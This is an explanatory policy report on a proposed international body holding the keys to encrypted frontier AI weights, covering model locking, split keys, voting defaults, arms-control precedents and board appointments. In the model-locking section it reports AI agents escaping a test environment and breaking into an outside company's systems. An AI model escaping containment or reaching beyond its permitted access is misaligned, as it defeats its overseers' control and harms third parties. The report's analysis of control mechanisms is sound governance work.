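# Accountability and legitimacy of a multinational authority over AI model keys

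## What a key-holding body would be, and who has proposed one

A key-holding body is a proposed international authority that would control the cryptographic keys to the most capable AI models. Developers would store these models in encrypted form, and the authority and its members would hold the keys, or enough pieces of them that no company or government could release or run a model alone. The idea is one of a larger group of proposals for international control of advanced AI, many of which borrow from nuclear arms control. The body's role would be narrower than a world regulator's, since it would only have to decide when the keys could be used and would not need to write safety law. No such body appears to exist as of December 2026.

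A key-holding body could deny a country an AI system of great economic and military value by withholding the key, or expose everyone else to whatever the system does by granting it. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding who controls the people who hold the keys.

### Weights, encryption and split keys

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on thousands of chips, until the model produces useful output. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for, and they are stored as an ordinary file. Once that file is stolen or published, nobody can recall it, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in, and pass on further copies.

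Encrypting a model's weights turns them into what looks like random noise, which only the holder of the key can turn back. The key is commonly 256 bits, while the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte or more, so there is much less to guard. A company could keep the encrypted weights on its own servers and still be unable to run the model without the key.

Chips cannot compute with numbers that stay encrypted at any practical speed, so a machine has to decrypt the model's weights to run it, and it holds a readable copy in memory while it does. On an ordinary machine, the operator can copy those weights, so the key-holding body's control ends the first time the key is used. A serious version of the proposal therefore needs special chips that decrypt the weights internally and never let a readable copy leave.

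Splitting the key addresses a different risk, that a single holder might be corrupt, coerced or careless. Threshold secret sharing turns the key into, say, nine key shares, such that any six can rebuild it but any five reveal nothing about it. Six is then the threshold, and the usual shorthand is "6 of 9". The key can still be rebuilt if three holders lose their shares or refuse to cooperate. Cutting the key in two and giving each of two parties a half is less robust, because if either loses its half, the model is gone for good.

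A related technique keeps the whole key inside a chip, which uses it only after checking digital signatures from enough parties. With this method, no one holds the entire key, as someone does when six shares are combined, but it requires more trust in the chip's manufacturer.

The board votes on whether to use a key, and the custodians, who physically hold the key or its shares, are supposed to act on the vote. The mathematics does not enforce this, so if six custodians agree among themselves, they can open the model whatever the board decided.

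### Model locking

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how the chips and the key-holder might work together. Their larger aim is a "compute pause button", a set of controls on computing hardware, including "model locking", that would let governments halt the training of AI systems above an agreed size.

In rough outline, a secure processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world and control everything that goes in or out. Any fragment of the weights that left the chip during training would be encrypted. The developer's researchers could still train and test the model on those chips, but to deploy it elsewhere or give it to someone else, the developer would need a decryption key from an oversight body, which would first assess the model's risks. Only authorised chips could then decrypt and run the model.

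The scheme also needs a law that confines large or high-risk training to chips with the lock, since developers would otherwise buy chips without it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would check compliance by auditing training sites and watching what known laboratories release. Watching releases seems weak against a government, because a state that broke the lock to use a model in secret would release nothing.

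They suggest that the oversight body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators, and do not choose among them. The choice matters to anyone drafting a charter, because a national regulator answers to one country's courts and legislature, a treaty organisation to its member states, and a consortium of evaluators to whoever set it up and pays for it. They spend only one sentence on the possibility that several parties might have to authorise a release jointly, which is the purpose of a multinational body, and describe it as a feature of "more advanced" schemes.

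Its proposers acknowledge that model locking does not stop misuse by the laboratory that trained the model, because the laboratory can run it internally throughout. They call this the main limitation. They describe locking as a tool to delay or gate deployment, and want it paired with controls that apply earlier, such as caps on computation.

Later events have made this caveat look more serious. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests. A key that controls release would not have prevented any of these incidents. Locking also doesn't work on models whose weights are already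 public.

### How far along the technology is

Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that model locking is one to five years of research away, citing a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They rate it as highly resistant to tampering if the hardware is secure, but difficult to build because it requires altering the chip.

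A later survey gives less encouragement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Model locking is not on the list. The nearest relative is multiparty control of training runs, where the parties' approval is needed before training starts and not before release. Ansari finds three versions in the literature:

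- Sastry and colleagues would have a run execute only when all required parties have signed it cryptographically.
- Belfield would require every party's approval before any large run begins.
- Petrie and colleagues would tie a chip's operating licence to the consent of all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments.

Ansari compares the mechanism to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. No prototype exists, and the mechanism gets the lowest grade, "speculative". The open questions include how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, and how to choose the signatories. The last two go beyond engineering. A chip designer can build in a time limit, but someone else has to decide whether a failure to respond counts as consent.

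The time needed may also be longer than "one to five years" suggests, because that figure covers only research. For a related mechanism, on-chip counters that measure how much computation a chip has done, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If locking chips took a similar path, which is a guess, they would be widespread five and a half to eight years after serious work began. Some of the parts already exist. NVIDIA's H100 chip has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture, and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. But the protected mode in the implementations Ansari reviews does not extend across many chips, and frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.

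Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that inspectors can tell afterwards that someone has interfered, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can with its monitoring of nuclear material. That standard is sensible for measuring computation but less reassuring for keys. Inspectors who find nuclear material missing may have weeks or months before anyone can turn it into a weapon, whereas a state that has extracted readable weights can run them the same day.

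Ansari writes that concentrating the power to disable chips remotely would create a point of geopolitical leverage many states would refuse to accept, and that designs for sharing this power among several jurisdictions exist only as concepts. The ability to withhold a model key is much the same kind of power. Some plans start with the institution rather than the chip, such as the "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium of states that ran the first global communications satellites. But the proposals closest to the hardware mostly leave the governing body unspecified.

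### Accountability and legitimacy

A body is accountable, as the term is used here, only if others can hold it to known standards, find out what it did, and penalize it if it fell short. A board that publishes every vote is still not accountable if nobody can dismiss, sue or defund it.

The information part of accountability will be unusually hard for this body because its reasons for refusing a key may include a developer's trade secrets or a description of how the model helps someone build a weapon, neither of which it can publish. Some people will have to see the full record on the public's behalf.

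Whom the body should answer to is a separate question. The standard treatment is *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, which contrasts two models. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who gave them their power. Under the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. These two groups largely coincide in a working democracy, because voters both elect the government and live under its laws, but they often differ in international bodies.

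The gap between those who give a key-holding body its power and those its decisions affect could be very wide. Its power would come from the governments that signed the treaty, and perhaps in practice from only the two or three whose developers build the models. The people affected would include the developer whose model stays locked, the hospitals and firms that wanted to use it, and the population of any country exposed to a cyberattack that an unlocked model made easier. The body could answer scrupulously to the US and Chinese governments, through audits, budgets and directors they could recall, without owing anyone else an explanation. It would then be a well-run institution under the delegation model, in which a body is accountable to those who gave it power, but hardly accountable at all under the participation model, in which it is accountable to those it affects.

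Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks that operate beforehand. A rule that six of nine parties must agree is a check because it stops any one of them from acting alone. It does not hold the six accountable if they agree on something reckless. The mathematics of split keys prevents unilateral action but does not provide accountability, though proposals sometimes read as if it did.

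Legitimacy has two senses. Normative legitimacy, which philosophers and lawyers argue about, is a body's actual right to decide. It depends on things like the consent of the body's members, fair procedure and respect for the rights of outsiders. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, is the belief among those affected that the body has this right. A body can have one without the other. People may accept a body that has no good claim to rule them, or reject a fair one because they have never heard of it or because their own government lost a vote.

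### Where the United States and China stand

The frontier states, home to the developers of the most capable models, are currently mainly the United States and China. Without them as members, a key-holding body would hold few keys to those models.

Both spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, at what Stanciuc describes as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He did not oppose dialogue but warned that it must not drift into global governance, and he urged each country to legislate for its own people, as Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*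 (2026) reports. A year earlier, he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Like China, Britain and France wanted more than national rules.

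This is not enough evidence to count China as a likely founder. Fu Cong does not endorse joint control over anyone's models, including Chinese ones, in any of these reports. China also called for more open-source cooperation at the same meeting, and publishing a model's weights puts it permanently beyond a key-holder's control.

Within days the two governments had agreed on something much smaller. The White House and China's State Council both announced a bilateral dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by or in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (both texts are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China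 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That topic is at least related to what a key-holding body would need to know.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held its own session that month. In his summit address that day, Trump repeated that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). But he later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

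The most concrete result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) summarises. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Of the three parts of accountability, the understanding has only the beginnings of a standard.

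The US government is meanwhile setting up domestic checks. On 3 December, officials met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies that had signed the White House's AI accord, and set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an external auditor for model safety. The companies also "will aim" to have a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under these arrangements, companies answer to their own boards and auditors while the US government observes, and foreign governments have no part.

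So a shared authority over model keys is a long way from either government's stated policy, and on the American side it runs directly against it. Policy on AI has moved quickly in 2026, though, and a draft written in a hurry after a bad incident would probably be worse than one written beforehand. Any charter would have to answer four questions:

- Who appoints the people in charge of the keys, and who oversees them and can remove them?
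- How does the board vote, and what happens to a model when the vote fails?
- To whom does the body answer: only to the states that created it, or also to those that live with its decisions?
- Who hears the complaint of a developer whose model stays locked, or of a country harmed by a model that the body released?

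## Deciding what the body may do, and what happens when it cannot agree

Before anyone can argue about votes, the drafters of a charter have to list the decisions that the board will vote on. Five are hard to avoid:

- Releasing a key, which includes deciding who may run the model, on which machines and for how long.
- Refusing a key. The board should have to record a refusal, with a date and a reason, because otherwise it can refuse an application by never getting round to it.
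- Suspending access to a model it has already released. This is possible only while the weights remain inside chips that the body can lock.
- Changing the rules, such as the tests a model must pass or the size above which a model needs a key at all.
- Admitting a member (and, less happily, suspending one).

Admission is the easiest decision to reduce to a checklist, because a state either has or hasn't ratified the treaty, opened its data centres to inspectors and paid its dues. If the charter leaves much more discretion than that, existing members will be tempted to use it to keep a rival out. Rule changes almost inevitably need judgment, because the board will make them when the old rules no longer fit the technology.

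Decisions about individual models are only partly technical. Staff can check whether a developer ran the required tests and whether the chips are genuine. Deciding whether the test results are good enough takes judgment, particularly for a model that would help many biologists but also a few people who want to poison others. On a board of governments, that judgment will be partly political, even if the charter describes it as technical.

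### Release criteria fixed in advance

The IAEA already runs a store of dangerous material under release criteria that its board set in advance. Its fuel bank, at a plant in Kazakhstan, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. The bank is a last resort for member states whose normal supply has failed.

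The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank and its criteria on 3 December 2010, according to the Arms Control Association (2015), years before the first uranium arrived. To receive fuel, a state must have had supply to a nuclear power plant disrupted by exceptional circumstances and be unable to buy fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* adds that it must be in good standing. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. The board does not vote on each request, so a member can't hold up a delivery over an unrelated quarrel with the applicant.

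Someone still has to judge whether fixed criteria have been met. When the fuel bank was under discussion, the Carnegie Endowment (2009) questioned whether the Director General could tell why a supply had failed, since the IAEA does not know what is in commercial fuel contracts and has no competence to rule on who broke one. No state appears to have drawn on the bank, so the criteria have not yet been tested in a real dispute.

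The bigger difficulty in copying the bank is that reactor fuel varies little, while each new AI model may do something its predecessors could not. The bank's criteria concern the state requesting fuel, and nobody has to reassess what the uranium might do. A charter could use the bank's approach for applicants (inspected, up to date on payments, using approved chips) and for models much weaker than those already in wide use. The board would still have to decide case by case on the most capable models, and would sometimes fail to reach a decision.

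### Why the default matters more than the vote count

A board of rivals will often fail to decide, so the default, meaning what happens to a model when there is no decision, will settle many cases. It will also shape the bargaining over the rest, because a member that likes the default can get its way by doing nothing.

Suppose a nine-member board needs six votes to pass any motion, and two frontier states, A and B, each have a veto. A developer in A applies for the key to a new model. The charter could keep the model locked unless the board passes a motion to approve it, or release the model on a set date unless the board passes a motion to object.

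| How the members line up | Locked unless the board approves | Released unless the board objects |
|---|---|---|
| Seven favour release; B and one other oppose it | Locked, because B vetoes the approval | Released, because the objection gets two votes |
| A and one other favour release; seven oppose it | Locked, because the approval gets two votes | Released, because A vetoes the objection |
| Five favour release; four oppose it | Locked, one vote short of approval | Released, two votes short of an objection |

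The outcome under either default is the same whether two members support the developer or seven. If the model stays locked until the board approves its release, B can keep it locked with a veto, and A's veto cannot help A's own developer. If the model is released unless the board objects, A can veto the objection and protect its developer even when the seven other members oppose release. The two defaults give the same result only when at least six members agree and neither A nor B is on the other side.

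A draft that specifies the threshold and the vetoes but not the default, meaning the outcome when members cannot agree, omits the rule that will decide most contested cases. The draft also needs a deadline for decisions. If the default is "locked until approved" and there is no deadline, any member that controls the agenda can block an application indefinitely without casting a vote.

### Three rules from arms control

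Diplomats have been writing rules like this for decades, mostly to cope with members who would prefer that nothing happened.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site on another party's territory. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and the inspection proceeds if eleven members support it, abstain or can't get instructions from home in time. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors. The council considers only afterwards whether the accuser abused its right and should bear some of the cost.

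Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of the Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of the request (Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The council has 51 members, so 22 of them can block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

Once inspectors are on the ground, the default reverses. They submit a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs a majority in favour, and so does an extension beyond 60 days. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the members vote to continue it. The negotiators seem to have set the default at each step to avoid the mistake they thought worse.

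Neither inspection rule has had a real test. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical convention took effect in 1997, and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force.

The "snapback" in Security Council Resolution 2231 allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return even if the Council could not agree. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from the sanctions. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that the countries most worried about cheating could not be sure of having the votes to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A single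 permanent member could thus bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, whereas normally its veto could have blocked their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, put forward the draft resolution to continue the relief (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025), then abstained on it. On 19 September, four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

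The draft fell five short of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto. The default changed the outcome even though no member changed its position. Under the Council's ordinary procedure, the countries that wanted sanctions would have needed a resolution to impose them. Their nine votes would have been just enough to pass one, if all nine had voted for it, but China and Russia had both voted to keep the relief, and either could have vetoed it.

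China, Russia and Iran called the notification "null and void" and maintain that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). The three European states reply that they followed the procedure exactly. Part of the disagreement is about whether the European states had first properly used the deal's own dispute process. They claim to have started it in January 2020, but Russia says it never began.

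States that reject the snapback can decline to apply the sanctions. A state that disputes a key-holding body's decision would have no such option if its chips would not decrypt the model, so it would have more reason to fight over whether the default had taken effect, and perhaps to attack the hardware. Drafters can use Galbraith's breakdown of such triggers into who may set the trigger off, by what standard, and how long it takes to have effect. Any state in the Iran deal could trigger the snapback if it believed another had broken the deal, and the snapback took effect after 30 days. Galbraith thinks such a low bar was worth its drawbacks in Iran's case but recommends higher ones for most other uses.

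The precedents suggest different defaults for different decisions about model keys. An unnecessary inspection costs money and may expose some secrets, but a late one may happen after the evidence is gone, so inspections should go ahead unless a large majority objects. A model's first release may be impossible to undo, so the model should stay locked until the board approves the release.

One argument against the locked default is that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives use out of sight, towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Gomes cites a network that US prosecutors say smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. He is writing about models whose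 weights anyone can download, and office workers using banned chatbots are weak evidence about states denied a frontier model, but the mechanism still seems plausible. If the board takes a year over each application, customers will go to developers outside the scheme. One remedy would be to allow supervised access on a few monitored machines for any application the board has not decided by its deadline, while keeping the weights locked everywhere else.

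### Changing the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the most detailed designs for rule changes in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The proposed device is a security processor attached to each AI chip that checks computations against a set of rules. It accepts new rules only if they carry the right cryptographic signatures. The device governs what a chip may compute, whereas a key-holding body governs which models can be decrypted, but the problem of updating the rules is much the same.

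In the basic version, a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. Every update expires, for instance after three months, and a chip without a valid one locks down. If the approvers can't all agree on a new update, a majority can extend the current one.

Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also means the rules can be no stricter than the least worried approver will accept. A larger set of approvers will probably include a less worried one and take longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat.

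The alternative is a supermajority, in which an update needs k of n votes. A state without enough votes to block an update risks the others, say, slowing down a type of chip that it mostly uses, or trying to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, which would in effect make each one's approval necessary. They put that share at n − k votes, which is one too few. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a state with three votes can still lose to the other six, so it needs four to block.

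Expiry dates are meant to make everyone install the latest rules, but an approver that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and so shut down everybody else's. The extension procedure exists for this reason, but the number of signatures it requires is hard to set. If one is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and quietly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, though a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. If extension takes a majority and there are only three approvers, any two can pressure the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a deadlock shut the chips down, on the grounds that all the major parties should have to consent to AI development. They think this would be easier to accept if the veto covered only research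 chips, while chips that run existing systems fell back on a simpler set of rules.

They call this fallback a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules have expired would still allow certain computations, including any that are small enough. Deadlock would then be less catastrophic, and states might more readily accept a supermajority without a veto. But they doubt that a major state would agree to being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions. The equivalent for a key-holding body would be a list of released models that no later deadlock could lock again.

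Under a ratchet, each new set of rules may only be more permissive than the last. It is easy to build, because when updates are optional, users will install only those that give them more freedom. A ratchet protects users from a board that turns abusive, but it also prevents the board from tightening the rules when it learns something alarming, or from forcing anyone to fix a security hole. This seems to rule it out for most purposes. Aarne and Petrie see a use for ratchets after a major incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves its extent unclear. The rules could start by banning nearly all large computations and then add exceptions.

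Most rule changes will be more routine than this, and a charter can treat them separately, as the test-ban treaty does. Amending the treaty's main text takes a majority of the parties at a special conference, with none voting against. For purely technical changes to the annexes, the Executive Council makes a recommendation, which passes if no party objects within 90 days and normally takes effect 180 days later. Those nine months were presumably short enough for rules about seismic stations, but a test for AI models could be out of date before it took effect.

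### Decisions that expire

A sunset clause ends a decision on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The argument for one starts from what the lawyer David Caron called the "reverse veto", which lets any permanent member of the Security Council keep a resolution with no end date in force by vetoing its repeal. The United States did this after the first Gulf War to prevent the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq. Resolution 678, which authorised that war, also had no end date, and the United States later cited it to justify the second. *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (Galbraith, 2015) presumes that the Council would have ended Resolution 678 before the second war if there had been an easier way to do so.

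The same thing could happen with keys. If the board releases a model indefinitely and the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer's home state can veto its withdrawal. If the release lasts only a year, that state needs the others' agreement to renew it, so the developer has a reason to answer their questions in the meantime.

Expiring releases burden the model's users. A hospital will be slow to build its systems around a model that could stop working because two governments have quarrelled over something else. Aarne and Petrie would start with updates that last about a month and lengthen them as the technology matures. A board could do the same with releases, perhaps starting at one year and moving to three after a clean record. Refusals should expire too, but expiry should lead to a new review rather than a release, because a model that was alarming when the board refused it may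 be unremarkable two years later.

A sunset clause takes effect on a fixed date regardless of events, whereas a trigger like the snapback can be used when there is a reason. Resolution 2231 had both. Its provisions were due to lapse after ten years, on 18 October 2025, and the three European states invoked the snapback seven weeks before that. The approaching deadline probably influenced their timing. They had offered to support an extension if Iran met conditions that included resuming cooperation with inspectors, and Iran had not met them. A sunset date forces a decision, but it also lets everyone know in advance when the crisis will come.

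Drafters could put an end date on the charter. The test-ban treaty has unlimited duration, with a conference to review it ten years after it takes effect, and if that conference agrees on nothing, the treaty continues. For AI, ten years is far too long. A charter that lapsed unless renewed would give dissatisfied members more leverage, but its drafters would have to decide what happens to the keys when it expires. If the keys go back to the developers, any state could free its own developers from the scheme by blocking the renewal.

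### Emergencies

Someone has to be able to act within hours if, for example, criminals use a released model to attack power grids. The natural candidate is the body's director, or a duty officer acting for the director around the clock. The test-ban treaty sets similarly short deadlines for its Director-General, who must acknowledge an inspection request within two hours, pass it to the state to be inspected within six and send it to all parties within 24.

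The board should have the power only to suspend access. A mistaken suspension does real harm, but the board can reverse it, whereas it may not be able to reverse a mistaken release. A suspension also has to take effect without notice. Galbraith points out that if an authorisation to use force expired 60 days after someone triggered it, the countries fighting might step up their attacks to finish in time. A developer that knew it would lose access to a model in a month could likewise run it at full capacity, or try to extract the weights.

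Aarne and Petrie describe a licensing scheme that would make it almost impossible to disable a chip. The chip would keep running if any one of several major states signed its licence, so disabling it would require all of them to agree to withhold their signatures. This protects well against a government that wants to cripple a rival, but it doesn't work against a signatory, which could keep signing licences for its own chips. Drafters can't fully achieve both protection from abuse and the ability to act against a signatory, and a short time limit on suspensions is probably the best compromise.

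If a suspension continues past its time limit until the board reverses it, one state with a veto can turn a three-day measure into a permanent ban. If it lapses unless the board confirms it, a state whose own developer is at fault can use its veto to end it. Removing the veto from the vote on extending a suspension would avoid both problems. The director might suspend a model for 72 hours, and a simple majority of the board might then extend that to 30 days, with the developer's home state allowed to speak but not to vote, as the inspected state is under the test-ban treaty. Anything longer would need the board's normal procedure. These numbers are illustrative, but frontier states might give up their veto over a 30-day suspension when they would not give it up over a permanent one.

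The charter would also have to bar a second suspension on the same facts, so that the director could not keep restarting the 72 hours. The test-ban treaty similarly limits temporary arrangements made when a monitoring station breaks down, which need the approval of the Executive Council and the consent of the states directly affected, and last at most a year, renewable for one more. The treaty also lets the council penalise a state for a frivolous or abusive inspection request by charging it for the preparations or by suspending its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. A state that raised false alarms about a competitor's model could face the same penalties.

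Some governments will also want an emergency power to release models. A country under cyberattack might ask for the key to a model that could find and fix the holes in its networks, and it would not want to wait for a board meeting. No official should be able to grant that request alone. But the board could approve particular models for particular emergencies in advance, for use only on chips it can lock again. The duty officer would then check that the conditions are met, much as the IAEA's Director General does with the uranium in Kazakhstan.

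## Appointing, auditing and removing the people in charge

All of these rules depend on the people who apply them. A director who can suspend a model at night could do so as a favour to one government, and custodians could ignore the board. A charter has to provide separately for appointments to the board and to the custodians' posts.

The jobs of board member and key custodian suit different people. Board members weigh one country's gain against another's risk, so governments will want representatives they can instruct. A custodian only has to check that the board took the decision by the required vote, that the decision covers the model in question and that it hasn't expired. Custodians who also judge whether the decision was wise become an unelected second board. Giving each board member a share of the key would be simpler, but then nobody outside the board could stop the key from being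 used improperly.

### Filling the board

The obvious model is the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Under the IAEA statute, the outgoing board fills some of the seats each year, in practice 13. It designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and, if any of eight regions has no state among the ten, adds the most advanced state from that region. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22, mostly by regional quota (five for Latin America and four for Africa, for example). Elected states serve two years and cannot be re-elected for the next term, but the board can designate the same state every year.

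In September 2026 the IAEA's conference elected eleven states to its board, including Angola, Brazil and Sweden, to serve until 2028, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*. The IAEA has 182 members, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, so about four out of five have no seat on the board at any given time.

The IAEA's model is attractive for AI because some board seats go to the states most advanced in the technology. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest something similar for a proposed organisation that would certify how well countries regulate AI. The states with the most advanced AI industries at the time would have more say, but other states would keep a voice, and the board would also include technical experts and civil society representatives. A charter written this way wouldn't have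 to name the United States and China, and another country could earn a seat by catching up. But Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA had an advantage, because the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. The leading AI states have less in common.

Reserved seats are a problem because the incumbents decide which countries count as advanced. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of argument about this. Around 1970 the United States itself described the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members". Since 2015 Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Iran is in dispute with the board, which oversees inspections of its nuclear programme, but the American description was much the same.

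Attempts to write a better test have failed. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for allocating the seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each one. Ranking countries in AI would be at least as contentious, because different countries may lead in chips, in research and in having the best model, and the order could change between annual meetings.

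Egypt argued in 1956 that states claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. For a key-holding body, a useful proof could be the number of models that a state's developers have placed under its locks. States would then gain influence by submitting to control, and a state that hid its best models would get no credit for them. The count would have to weight models by capability, or a state could gain influence by depositing a hundred trivial ones.

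The IAEA's board has also become almost impossible to enlarge. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would raise it to 43 members. Two thirds of all member states must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and Mayhew reports that 68 had done so by 2025. The IAEA counts two thirds of its current membership, so the number required has risen from 96 states in 2007 to 120 in 2025 and 122 with today's 182 members. In addition, 90% of those voting in the General Conference must confirm a list that assigns every member to a region. No official list exists, and several governments told Mayhew that even a draft would be too sensitive to discuss.

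A state cannot stand for election unless a regional group has admitted it, and twelve states still belong to no group. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than 30 years and succeeded only after it announced in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat. A new charter could assign each state to a region on the day it joins. It could also fix the number of acceptances an amendment needs when members adopt the amendment, so that states joining later don't increase that number.

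*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would ban AI training above a set size. The treaty has no model keys to guard, but it describes its governing bodies in enough detail to compare. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General to run a technical body that tracks chips and monitors research. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto any decision of the technical body.

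The council can invite other parties to debate and show them sensitive information, but they get no vote. There is also no assembly where the remaining parties could elect anyone or reject a budget. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the IAEA's board, but that board is rather different because it has 35 members and reports to a conference of all members. They reason that no agreement works without both countries, and that having fewer parties makes it easier to change the rules quickly. That may well be right for the first year, but the arrangement leaves every other country dependent on two governments it cannot remove. The draft says only that the council "can be expanded" by negotiation.

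The United Nations appointed individuals rather than states to its scientific panel on AI. Three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General proposed 40, according to AP (2026). The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. They serve in a personal capacity, so no government should be instructing them (Secretary-General's statement, in Qazinform's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel*).

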